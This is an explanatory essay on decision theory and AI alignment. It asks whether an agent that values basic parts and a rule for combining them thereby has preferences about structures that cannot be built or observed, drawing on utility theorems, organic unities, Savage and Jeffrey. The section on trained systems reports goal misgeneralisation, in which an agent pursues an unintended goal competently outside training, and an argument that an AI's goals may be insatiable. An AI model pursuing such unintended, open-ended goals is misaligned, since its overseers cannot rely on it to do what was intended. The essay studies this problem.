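# Preferences over abstractions: how valuing basic parts can lead an agent to value things that cannot be built or observed

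## The claim and the terms it needs

Preferences over abstractions are preferences about things an agent can describe, whether or not it will ever encounter them. An agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. The subject is part of decision theory, the formal study of choice, and of artificial intelligence research, where designers want to know what a machine trained on a limited range of situations will value outside that range. One claim is that an agent that values the basic parts of its world, and has a rule for valuing combinations of them, already has preferences about everything those parts could form, including things nobody can build and things nobody can observe.

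### World-models and what they contain

A world-model is an agent's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of a system's next state, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A world-model can therefore be incomplete, just as a weather model can forecast rain while omitting most details of the atmosphere.

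An ontology is the set of kinds and relations that a world-model uses to describe the world. Its building blocks are the elements it treats as basic, such as atoms, grid cells or sensory features. A structure is anything that can be described as a combination of building blocks. For example, the ontology of a child with a box of red and blue wooden bricks has two kinds of brick and a few ways for one brick to sit on another. The child's world-model also includes some physics, learned from towers collapsing, so the child can picture a tower that leans too far and know that it would fall.

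Much of a world-model consists of latent variables, quantities the agent infers rather than observes directly. The essay *The Pointers Problem* counts trees, rocks and cars among them, since the eyes receive only light. It adds that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

Many trained machines learn a direct route from situation to action, and no designer puts a world-model into them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one forms anyway if the machine is capable enough. Their procedure gives an agent either-or goals and infers, from the action it picks, which alternative it has the better chance of achieving. Enough such choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals of up to n successive sub-goals (n greater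 than 1), with a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0 and n = 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partly observed environments and to agents that act partly at random, whose choices yield a less accurate model.

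These theorems are not enough to support the claim. Relative errors can be very large for rare events, so a capable agent may still know little about unusual structures. A list of transition probabilities also falls short of an ontology, because an agent could predict well without representing the world as parts that it can recombine.

### Values on parts and values on wholes

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the larger number. The numbers represent preferences and need not measure pleasure. In the simplest version, any other assignment that keeps the same order represents the preferences equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. The preferences must be complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as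 high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C). Richens and colleagues point out that current AI agents do not satisfy the classical rationality assumptions, so the weaker term "learned evaluation" is safer for trained systems. It means the part of the system that scores situations, whether or not the scores amount to a full utility function.

A combination rule gives the value of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. Suppose each red brick in a tower is worth 2 points to the child and each blue brick 1 point, and each overhang, where a brick juts out from the one below, adds 1 point. The tower's value is the total. The numbers only represent which towers the child likes better, and the child doesn't calculate them.

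The claim then has three steps:

1. Values on the building blocks, together with a combination rule, give a value to every structure that the building blocks can form.
2. An ontology can describe more structures than can exist, and more than the agent could ever observe.
3. The agent therefore has preferences about structures that are out of its reach.

Step 1 resembles a view in the philosophy of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that a person's overall preferences follow completely from partial ones, such as preferences about the cost and the beauty of a building. Others think that people construct an overall preference only when asked for it. If they are right, a structure that nobody has considered may not yet have a value. The analogy is also imperfect, because cost and beauty are aspects of a building, while bricks are pieces of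 it. The values of the pieces also don't determine the value of the whole without a combination rule.

Step 2 is easy to check with towers of ten bricks, identical except in colour, stacked in a single column. Each brick above the lowest either sits flush with the one below or juts out to the left or right by three quarters of its length. There are 1,024 colour patterns and 19,683 arrangements, which makes 20,155,392 describable towers. Any overhang of that size makes a tower fall, so only the 1,024 flush towers can stand. The best of these is all red and worth 20 points. The best describable tower is also all red and is worth 29 points, but it has nine overhangs and would fall.

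The closest source for step 3 is *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that human values are a function of latent variables in people's world-models, some of which may correspond to nothing in the world. However, the essay focuses on how a machine could learn such values and does not derive them from values placed on parts. No single work appears to argue for all three steps, so the combined argument draws on separate literatures.

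The choice of building blocks also matters. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes agents whose utility depends only on their own sensory input. For these agents, a structure is a sequence of sensations. The world can never produce some of these sequences, but none is unobservable, so part of step 3 does not apply.

### Four ways to be out of reach

"Out of reach" covers four different situations.

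| Case | Do the building blocks exist? | Do the laws of the agent's world allow the structure? | Does the structure exist? | Can the agent detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unphysical | Yes | No | No | Nothing to detect |
| Unrealised | Yes | Yes | Never | Nothing to detect |
| Unobservable | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Missing building blocks | No | No clear answer | Not as described | Nothing to detect |

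The overhanging towers are unphysical, and so is the perpetual motion machine that *The Pointers Problem* gives as an example of a concept without an object. The laws of the world rule them out, whatever the agent believes, so a child who has never seen a collapse may still try to build the 29-point tower.

Unrealised structures are possible but never built. A child who built a new flush tower every day would need almost three years to get through all 1,024, and most of them will probably never be built by anyone. An unobservable structure may be real. For example, another child could have built a tower last year and put the bricks away without leaving a trace. A more serious example, also from *The Pointers Problem*, is the happiness of strangers whom one will never meet or hear of.

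A different problem arises when the basic parts an agent values don't exist. Suppose an older sibling has told the child that certain bricks are magic, and the child values those most. A tower of these bricks may stand, but none of them is magic (ghosts are the usual example in the literature). With a leaning tower, the child knows what they value but cannot have it, whereas here the child has to decide whether anything in a corrected ontology deserves the old value. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is a machine whose goal, a certain temperature, depends on the movement of atoms, and which then adopts a quantum physics in which atoms are not fundamental.

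### Three readings of "cares about"

An agent can care about a structure in an evaluative, choice or action sense, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

In the evaluative sense, an agent has a preference about a structure when its evaluation gives the structure a number, which ranks it above or below other structures. This is close to the encyclopedia's definition of preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. The agent never has to carry out the evaluation. *The Pointers Problem* observes that, to choose well, an agent needs to know only how its utility changes with the things its actions influence, so the function can extend to people the agent has never thought about. If the three steps hold, they establish preferences only in this sense.

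In the choice sense, valuing a structure means that the agent would take it if offered. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states, though economists largely did not follow him. The structures at issue here are hard to offer. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a character named Marty may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, but Marty cannot choose that outcome. Experimenters can only offer such options hypothetically. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this with seven language models, asking each to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. For each model and domain, a single ranking was fitted to some of the choices and predicted the others with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test, requiring twenty models to perform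 the tasks they chose, because stated preferences may differ from those shown in conduct.

In the action sense, the agent does something now because of the structure. This resembles the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The theory fits impossible objects badly, because someone who would like pi to be rational, or never to have been born, can do nothing about it. Defenders can reply that these are mere wishes, not desires, or that the disposition exists but reasonable people seldom act on it.

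Theorems about utility functions bear mainly on the evaluative sense, and answers to hypothetical questions bear at most on the choice sense. Only an agent's behaviour can show that it values something in the action sense. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between its models' utilities and their behaviour, so the models' orderly rankings are not enough to show this. Inaction, however, does little to prove that an agent doesn't value something. *The Pointers Problem* argues that a person's choices cannot show how much that person values the happiness of people those choices never affect, yet the person may value it a good deal.

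### Why the claim matters for trained systems

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the system could do the intended task in the new situation but behaves consistently with a different one. The system need not have an internal goal or a "desire".

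The claim matters here because training covers few structures, while a combination rule assigns values to all of them. A rule that gives no points for overhangs agrees with the child's rule on all 1,024 towers that can stand and disagrees on the 20,154,368 that cannot, so no amount of experience with standing towers would tell the two rules apart. The difference is harmless until the child gets bricks that lock together. The child can then build the overhanging towers, and does so with all the skill learned on the straight ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the general danger that, where the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Training may also produce an agent that pursues the right one. The claim would add a reason to expect that the agent's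 values already extend to the untested cases.

An open-ended objective is one that no attainable state fully satisfies, so more or better is always possible. It differs from an open-ended system, which *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) defines as one that continually generates things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Such a system might have no fixed objective.

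The child's rule is open-ended if the supply of bricks is unlimited, since another red brick always adds 2 points. With only ten bricks, it is open-ended in another way, because the best tower that can stand scores 9 points less than the best one the child can describe. A child who is content with any tower worth 15 points has the same ontology and the same liking for red, but can stop after building one. So whether an objective is open-ended depends on the form of the combination rule, not on the values of the parts alone.

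*Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that complicated goals will probably still be endless. A whole set of goals becomes insatiable if even one of them can never be fully satisfied, or if the AI can never be certain that it has achieved one of them. Preferences about unobservable structures could plausibly be of the second kind, because no observation could settle whether the agent had succeeded. But the argument works only if the agent cares in the action sense. An agent that rates a slightly surer success slightly higher has a preference for it, but whether it would spend resources on that preference depends on how much it would have to give up and on what it believes its actions can change.

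## The formal argument: how value passes from parts to wholes

Values on building blocks, together with a rule for combining them, give a value to every structure made from those blocks. This step of the claim follows from the unique homomorphic extension theorem, which can be proved in a few lines. Logicians use the same theorem to show that the truth or falsity of a long sentence follows from that of its parts. It is much less clear what combination rule an agent has, and whether the agent's behavior could reveal it.

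### From building blocks to every finite structure

Each structure has a recipe, which mathematicians call a term. Two clauses define the terms:

1. Every building block is a term.
2. If f is a way of combining n things, and t₁, …, tₙ are terms, then f(t₁, …, tₙ) is a term.

If the blocks are red and blue bricks and "on" is the only way to combine them, then on(red, blue) is a red brick on a blue one, and on(red, on(blue, red)) is a tower of three bricks.

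The agent's values come in at two places. Each block x has a value v₀(x). Each way of combining, f, has a matching operation F, which takes the values of the parts and returns the value of the whole. Exactly one valuation v then meets both of these conditions:

v(x) = v₀(x) for every building block x

v(f(t₁, …, tₙ)) = F(v(t₁), …, v(tₙ)) for every combination

Exactly one such valuation exists. Working upwards from the blocks and computing the value of each whole from the values of its parts produces one. It is unique because if v and w both meet the conditions, they agree on the blocks, and whenever they agree on the parts of a structure, they also agree on the structure, since F has the same inputs both times. Every finite structure takes finitely many steps to build, so v and w agree on all finite structures. The theorem does not assign a value to an endless row of bricks, because building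 one would take infinitely many steps.

The argument requires each structure to have only one recipe. Strings of letters can break this condition, because joining AA to B and joining A to AB both produce AAB. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, adding the values gives 2 for both recipes. Averaging them gives 0.5 for the first recipe and 0.75 for the second, so it doesn't assign the string a single value. Building every string one letter at a time from the left fixes this, because each string then has only one recipe.

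Without the operations, the values of the blocks don't determine the value of anything built from them. The child with the bricks could consistently give a red brick on a blue one 3 points, 0 or minus 10. Neither clause mentions the laws of the world, so a tower that would fall is as valid a term as one that would stand. Once the agent has the operations, the tower that would fall has a value too.

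### Four cells and one law

A simple example is a world of four cells in a row, each holding A or B, whose only law forbids two adjacent As. Of the 16 possible strings, 8 are legal.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of As in a string. In the theorem's terms, the empty string is worth 0, appending an A adds 1, and appending a B adds nothing. The table shows this count for all 16 strings, next to a penalised count that subtracts 3 for each adjacent pair of As.

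| Strings | Legal? | Count of As | Penalised count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBB | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| ABBB, BABB, BBAB, BBBA | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| ABAB, ABBA, BABA | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| AABB, BAAB, BBAA | No | 2 | −1 |
| AABA, ABAA | No | 3 | 0 |
| AAAB, BAAA | No | 3 | −3 |
| AAAA | No | 4 | −5 |

Under the plain count, the five best strings have three or four As, and all are illegal. The best legal strings score 2. With the penalty, the value of AAAA falls from 4 to −5 because it contains three adjacent pairs, and no illegal string is better than BBBB. The two utilities still assign the same value to every legal string, because a legal string has no adjacent pair to penalise.

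No experience of the legal world can therefore distinguish the two utilities. Someone who watched the agent choose forever between legal strings, or between gambles with legal strings as prizes, would see the same choices under either utility. An agent that learned its utility from rewards for legal strings could not tell them apart either, which is how misgeneralisation can arise in trained agents. To distinguish them, one would need something else, such as the agent's answer to a question about AAAA, an inspection of its internal rule, or a reason to expect simple rules over complicated ones.

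The penalty of 3 is arbitrary. With a penalty of k for each adjacent pair of As, AABA is worth 3 − k and AAAA is worth 4 − 3k, while the scores of legal strings don't depend on k. If k is less than 1, the best string is illegal. If k is greater than 1, the best string is legal, and the agent would gain nothing from a change in the law. So an agent can have a definite preference about every impossible string and still prefer none of them to the best legal one.

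Longer rows make the problem worse. With 20 cells, only 17,711 of the 1,048,576 strings are legal, which is less than 2 per cent. The best legal string has 10 As and the best describable one has 20.

The two utilities also differ in how much information they need. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, describes utility as compositional when the utilities of the parts, taken in order, settle the utility of the whole:

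U(x, y) = F(U(x), U(y))

An equivalent test is to swap one part for another of equal value and see whether the whole keeps its value. The plain count passes this test, but the penalised count fails. Under the penalised count, AB and BA are both worth 1, but adding an A to the end of each gives ABA, worth 2, and BAA, worth −1, so the new value cannot be calculated from the old value alone.

The theorem still covers the penalised count, because it allows values to be any kind of object. It is enough to define a string's value as the pair of its score and its last cell. AB then has the value (1, B) and BA has (1, A). Adding an A raises the score by 1 if the last cell is B and lowers it by 2 if the last cell is A.

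The same comparison applies to an agent that has no opinion about illegal strings. Its rule would have to give ABA a value and BAA none, so it too would need to keep track of the last cell. A rule that uses only scores cannot limit its values to legal strings. The simplest rules therefore give values to impossible structures automatically, and an agent needs additional information to avoid having them. Many agents would have that information, since their world-models include the law, but their evaluations need not use it.

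Which rule a learner acquires depends on the learner. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved a result about kernel models, which score a new input by its similarity to the inputs seen in training and which approximate some neural networks. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. The score of a new input is then a sum, with one term for each of its components and one for each combination of its components that appeared together in training. For inputs with two components, the score of a training example is

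f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

but an unseen pair loses the last term and gets only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

For the four cells, the result means that a model trained on the eight legal strings has no term for two adjacent As, so it could not represent a special penalty for them. If the model uses only single-cell terms and fits the legal strings exactly, it must give AAAA a score of 4, as the plain count does. A model that also uses terms for combinations may give a different score, because Lippl and Stachenfeld found that such models partly memorise their training examples even when they extract the correct rule.

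Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, three common designs for processing images, and found that the theory captured their behaviour on additive tasks of this kind. This is good evidence that some learners extend values to new combinations by adding up familiar pieces, but not that all do. The same theorem implies that these kernel models cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C, which people do easily.

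### Working back from wholes to parts

Economists usually approach the subject from the other end. They begin with preferences between wholes and ask whether values on the parts could account for them. The simplest possibility is an additive utility, in which each part makes its own contribution:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

The contributions can differ by position, so an A in the first cell may be worth more than an A in the last.

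An additive utility requires a kind of independence called separability. Weirich gives the example of a diner who prefers ham to beef whether or not the sandwich has cheese, and who prefers cheese with either meat. Gloves lack this independence if a pair needs one left and one right. The better choice of glove then depends on whether the other glove is a left or a right, so no ranking of single gloves agrees with the ranking of pairs.

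The economist Gerard Debreu proved the central theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished 2013), and Wakker (1988) gives a general version in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. Suppose that options have at least three components that matter, that each component varies over a connected range such as the real numbers, and that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous (a small change in an option never makes preferences jump). Then an additive utility exists if and only if preferences are coordinate independent, meaning that if two options share a component, changing it in the same way in both never reverses the preference between them.

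When only two components matter, the theorem needs a further condition. The additive utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The economist W. M. Gorman strengthened Debreu's theorem in 1968 by showing that a weaker form of independence is enough.

These theorems derive numerical values for parts from a ranking of wholes alone. Because they assume preferences about wholes, they don't show that an agent with values on parts must have such preferences.

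They also assume that the options form a full product set, in which every value of one component occurs with every value of the others. For the four cells, this would mean that the agent already ranks AAAA against ABAB. The theorems could not then be used to show that it does. (They do not apply directly to the cells in any case, because a cell cannot change gradually from B to A. Exact conditions exist for finite sets of options, but Wakker notes that they form an infinite sequence of axioms with no straightforward test.)

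Additivity becomes harder to establish when some combinations are missing. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, gives an example with only four options, ranked from best to worst:

(1, 1, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0, 0)

The top two options both begin with 1, 1, and the one ending in 0, 0 ranks above the one ending in −1, 1. The bottom two both begin with 0, 0, and the order of the endings is reversed. No additive utility can produce both rankings. Yet these preferences satisfy coordinate independence, which only covers changes to one shared component at a time. Using it to reveal the contradiction would require intermediate options that begin with 1, 0 or 0, 1, and there are none.

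Several later works support the same conclusion. Wakker and Chateauneuf (1993) showed that preferences over part of a product set can be additive in the neighbourhood of every option without being additive overall. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* (1996) proves that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative utilities needs two extra conditions when some combinations are absent. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

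The four-cell example shows why the missing combinations matter. The penalised count is not separable over all 16 strings, because changing the first cell from B to A adds 1 if the second cell holds B but subtracts 2 if it holds A. On the legal strings, however, the penalised count equals the plain count, which is additive. An observer could therefore confirm additivity in every case that arises and still be wrong about AAAA.

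If the observer could assume additivity across all 16 strings, the legal scores would determine the value of AAAA. BBBB is worth 0 and each string with a single A is worth 1, so an A must add 1 in every position, and AAAA must be worth 4. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which the observer has no way to check in the legal world.

### Organic unities

The best-known objection to adding up values comes from ethics. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) explains that the simplest account of how well a life goes adds up the values of its days. The philosopher G. E. Moore warned against this kind of addition in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its ...". He called wholes whose value differs from that sum "organic".

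Moore's example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness very valuable, although the object has little value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone cannot account for the difference, because awareness of some other things is worth very little. The great value appears only when the two are combined. Moore also insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it, so the extra value belongs to the whole rather than to either part.

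Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, but people's preferences follow the same pattern. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, mentions a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

Such cases do not contradict the unique-extension theorem, which allows any operation on values, not only addition. But Moore's example may be a problem for more than addition. Moore notes that many people think a beautiful object has no value when nobody is aware of it. If they are right, replacing it with a dull object that also has no value leaves the values of the parts unchanged but makes the whole worth much less. The example then fails the swapping test, so no operation on the values of the parts alone can be correct, just as no operation on scores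 alone can produce the penalised count. The operation must also take into account what the parts are like.

A defender of additivity can reply that the critics have chosen the wrong parts. Brown discusses an example that the philosopher Graham Oddie based on Kant, in which happiness is good for a virtuous person to have and bad for a vicious one. Suppose a happy virtuous person has a value of 6, an unhappy virtuous person 4, an unhappy vicious person 2 and a happy vicious person 0. These values are not additive if the parts are virtue and happiness, because happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one. They become additive if the parts are virtue and getting what one deserves, because virtue then adds 4 and getting what one deserves adds 2 in every case.

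The same move works for the four cells. If an adjacent pair of As counts as a part, the penalised count is a sum of 1 for each A and −3 for each pair. But this doesn't support the claim that value passes automatically from the original blocks, because the value of a single A doesn't determine that a pair is worth −3, just as the values of virtue and happiness don't determine the value of desert. Oddie's version of additivity also requires every feature of one kind to be compatible with every feature of another, which is the full product set requirement in a different form. The cells don't meet this requirement because the law rules out adjacent As.

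Brown argues that the importance of additivity depends on what the parts are. If they are propositions, to which some decision theorists assign utility directly, additivity places almost no restriction on the values of wholes. For example, suppose three possible situations are worth 6, 4 and 2, and the parts of each are the statements that the other two do not obtain. The values add up if "not the first", "not the second" and "not the third" are worth 0, 2 and 4. The first situation contains "not the second" and "not the third", and 2 + 4 = 6. One can always find such numbers by solving a set of equations, whatever the situations are worth, but this method works out the values of the parts from the values of the wholes.

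When the parts can exist on their own, additivity is a real restriction, and Brown thinks it an implausible one. The contrast between two halves of a painting may be what makes it good, although neither half has any contrast by itself. Bricks, atoms and the cells of a grid can also exist on their own, or nearly so, and an agent that values them could easily value their arrangement in ways that can't be predicted from the separate parts. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle of organic unities, but the claim about preferences requires only that some agents rank things as if organic unities were real values.

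"Automatically" is therefore correct in one sense, because an agent with a complete combination rule needs no further act of valuing to have a preference about a new structure. But the values of the blocks don't produce the rule, and the rule may need a good deal of information about the parts. The plain count needs only a number, while the penalised count also needs the last cell. In the extreme case, the rule keeps a full description of every part and looks up the value of each whole separately. The theorem still holds there, but it is empty because any assignment of values would satisfy it.

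The extreme case is unrealistic for large worlds, because a row of 100 cells has more than 10³⁰ strings, far too many for an agent to store a separate value for each. An agent of limited size must either leave most of them without a value or use a general rule much shorter than the list. A short rule that covers all the legal strings will often cover illegal ones too, as the plain count does. This makes it plausible that many agents value structures they have never encountered, though it does not show whether they value them highly.

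### Relations and objects not yet conceived

So far the building blocks have come from a fixed list, but people's concepts are more flexible. In the online dialogue *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, the researcher Daniel C points out that the word "behind" applies to things nobody has thought of yet. Someone who learns of two new objects can understand at once what it means for one to be behind the other. Daniel C calls such words higher-order terms because they describe relations between other things.

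Higher-order terms are hard to represent in some common kinds of world-model. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of variables and the influences between them. Each variable gets its meaning from its links to the others, so the network doesn't specify how to interpret a variable added later. Likewise, the activity of one artificial neuron is a number whose meaning depends largely on where the neuron sits in the network.

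Daniel C therefore looks for pieces of a world-model that carry their own meaning with them. A piece is relationally complete if one can interpret it without consulting the rest of the model. Its meaning is the set of sensory histories that would produce it. The argument that such pieces can be combined is a proof sketch in three steps:

1. Sensory inputs are relationally complete, by assumption.
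2. A collection of relationally complete pieces is relationally complete. Its meaning is the set of histories that fit all of them.
3. If a function f takes such a collection as input and returns x, the pair (f, x) is relationally complete. Its meaning is the set of all inputs for which f returns x.

Repeating the third step gives concepts of any depth. Each function needs to specify only how it uses its immediate inputs, because those inputs already include how they were derived. Daniel C compares this to a game of telephone in which every messenger can explain how the message was derived from the original, so nobody has to ask the earlier messengers.

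The sketch assumed an order in which the functions run, but the pieces did not contain that information. Daniel C corrects this in the same dialogue by adding to each piece a rule that identifies which other pieces must be computed before it. Another component records how later pieces use the piece's result.

The starting assumption is more doubtful. Alfred Harwood, another participant, objects that two people can hear the same speech and take different meanings from it if only one of them knows the language. Daniel C replies that the meaning is the set of environments that could have produced the sound, which doesn't depend on the listener. This answers the objection, but only by using "meaning" in a narrow sense. That sense also creates a problem for valuing things that cannot be observed. If the meaning of a concept is a set of sensory histories, two hypotheses that predict exactly the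 same histories have the same meaning. In these terms, a happy stranger would be indistinguishable from a miserable one if neither could ever affect what the agent perceives.

The proof sketch extends meanings from basic elements to every combination of them, just as the unique-extension theorem extends values. But relational completeness concerns what an agent can represent, not what it prefers. To have a preference about a relation it can represent, the agent would also need an evaluation that applies to that relation.

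An agent that values relations can have preferences about structures made of blocks that were not in its ontology when it acquired its values. Suppose we add a third letter, C, to the four-cell world. There are now 81 strings, and the 65 that contain a C have no value under the plain count until the agent decides what a C is worth. But an agent that gives one point for each pair of neighbouring cells that match can score these strings immediately. It gives CCCC 3 points, the same as AAAA, although it has never had any attitude to C.

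Daniel C expects an existing concept to extend to a new object only to the extent that the object resembles those the concept usually applies to. "Behind" works well for a new piece of furniture, but it is unclear what it would mean for one number to be behind another. It would be equally unclear how a value attached to that relation applies to numbers.

There is little formal work to build on here. Researchers on natural latents, led by John Wentworth, study which concepts different minds would form from the same environment, and look for information that many parts of the environment share. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, posted in June 2026, criticizes this work for returning to the same few examples, chiefly a volume of gas and the category of dogs, with occasional teacups, biased coins and trees. Its own test cases add balls, oranges, a particular dog, monogamy and consciousness, which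 are also nouns. The post deliberately leaves out verbs, adjectives, and relations such as time, causality and locality, and acknowledges that it has not started on parts and composition.

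## What decision theory says about preferring the impossible

A combination rule can give a value to a structure that could never exist, but decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent has preferences about such structures. Leonard Savage's theory requires some of these preferences, while Richard Jeffrey's leaves them undefined once the agent is certain that the structure is impossible.

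### Savage's constant acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent ranks the acts. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain postulates, the agent chooses as if it had a probability P for each event and a utility u for each consequence. If act f has consequence c₁ when event E₁ occurs, c₂ when E₂ occurs, and so on, its expected utility is

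EU(f) = P(E₁)u(c₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(cₙ)

and the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

Gaifman and Liu (2015) retell Savage's omelet example in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, with a cook named John. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
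| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

John's ranking of these three acts is not enough to determine a utility for each consequence, so under the theory he must rank many more. Gaifman and Liu point out that Savage's proof tacitly assumes that every consequence has a constant act, an act that has that consequence in every state. Constant acts are useful because a choice between two of them is a choice between two consequences, with no uncertainty about the result. But one of them yields a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. John must rank this act against throwing the egg away, even though performing it would take a miracle.

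Describing the consequences more simply doesn't solve the problem. In another of Savage's examples, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit. She could own a racquet in any state, so a constant act that gives her one is possible. But a racquet is worth more to her near a tennis court than on a beach, and Savage needed consequences whose value doesn't depend on the state. He therefore suggested fuller descriptions, such as a refreshing swim with friends. The constant act for that consequence would have to provide a swim even at a picnic with no water nearby.

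Money avoids the difficulty, since someone can pay John the same sum whether the egg is good or rotten. Gaifman and Liu reply that it is unclear what it would mean for a sum of money to be equivalent to a six-egg omelet when John's task is to finish the omelet. They also think the main attraction of Savage's theory is that we can use it to evaluate things other than money and goods.

In 1970, the economist Peter Fishburn made the standard complaint that different states may have different possible consequences, and may even have none in common. He knew of no axioms that avoided the problem and left it open. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* extends the complaint beyond constant acts. Because Savage's theory covers every function from states to consequences, it forces an agent to rank acts that the agent thinks are impossible, such as using a coin flip to control whether a nuclear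 attack occurs.

Gaifman and Liu showed that two constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences. Suppose the two acts are receiving a prize and receiving nothing. For any act that John ranks between them, he is indifferent between that act and a bet that gives him the prize if some event E occurs. The utility of the act is the probability of E. If John likes breaking the egg into the bowl exactly as much as a 70 per cent chance of the prize, that act has a utility of 0.7, and he can make this comparison without considering a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

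Their repair still leaves some impossible acts. John has to rank bets on every event in the theory, but if nobody could find out whether an event had occurred, nobody would know whether to pay out a bet on it.

Savage's theory therefore gives the claim little support. Its acts form a full product set, with one component for each state, so it assumes preferences about impossible combinations, as the theorems on additive utility do. The repair suggests that an agent can choose rationally in everyday problems without most of these preferences. Once John has probabilities and utilities, the formula does give the impossible omelet a value, much as a combination rule gives a value to every structure, but this is a preference only in the evaluative sense.

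### Jeffrey's desirabilities

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats acts, states and consequences alike as propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. The agent gives each proposition a probability P and a desirability V, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. The theory is often called Jeffrey-Bolker, because the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms. Its central rule is that the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. For any propositions E and A,

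V(E) = [P(E and A) V(E and A) + P(E and not A) V(E and not A)] / P(E)

The world of four cells shows how this works. Suppose an agent is certain of the law against adjacent As, thinks the eight legal strings equally likely, and values each string by its number of As. Three legal strings begin with A: ABBB, ABAB and ABBA. One of them ends in A and is worth 2, and the other two are worth 1.5 on average. The desirability of "the first cell holds A" is therefore (⅛ × 2 + ²⁄₈ × 1.5) / ⅜, or about 1.67. (The full theory assumes that every proposition can be divided further, so each string here stands for many more detailed possibilities.)

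The formula gives 0/0 for "the first two cells both hold A", because this proposition has a probability of zero. We also can't work out its desirability from that of a more general proposition. If we divide "the first cell holds A" according to what the second cell holds, the case with two As has a weight of zero, so the average is 1.67 whether that case's desirability is 4, −5 or any other number.

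As a result, an agent certain of the law has the same desirabilities under the plain count of As and the penalised count, because the two differ only on illegal strings. On Jeffrey's theory, there is therefore no fact about which count the agent values.

In this theory, whether an agent can assign a desirability to something depends on the agent's beliefs, not on the actual laws of its world. A child who has never seen a tower collapse can assign a desirability to a leaning tower, and so can a child who thinks the tower has a one-in-a-billion chance of standing. Something the agent can't observe, such as the happiness of a distant stranger, can also have both a probability and a desirability. Things that don't exist have desirabilities too, provided that the agent isn't certain they never will. The claim therefore holds for everything except what the agent has completely ruled out.

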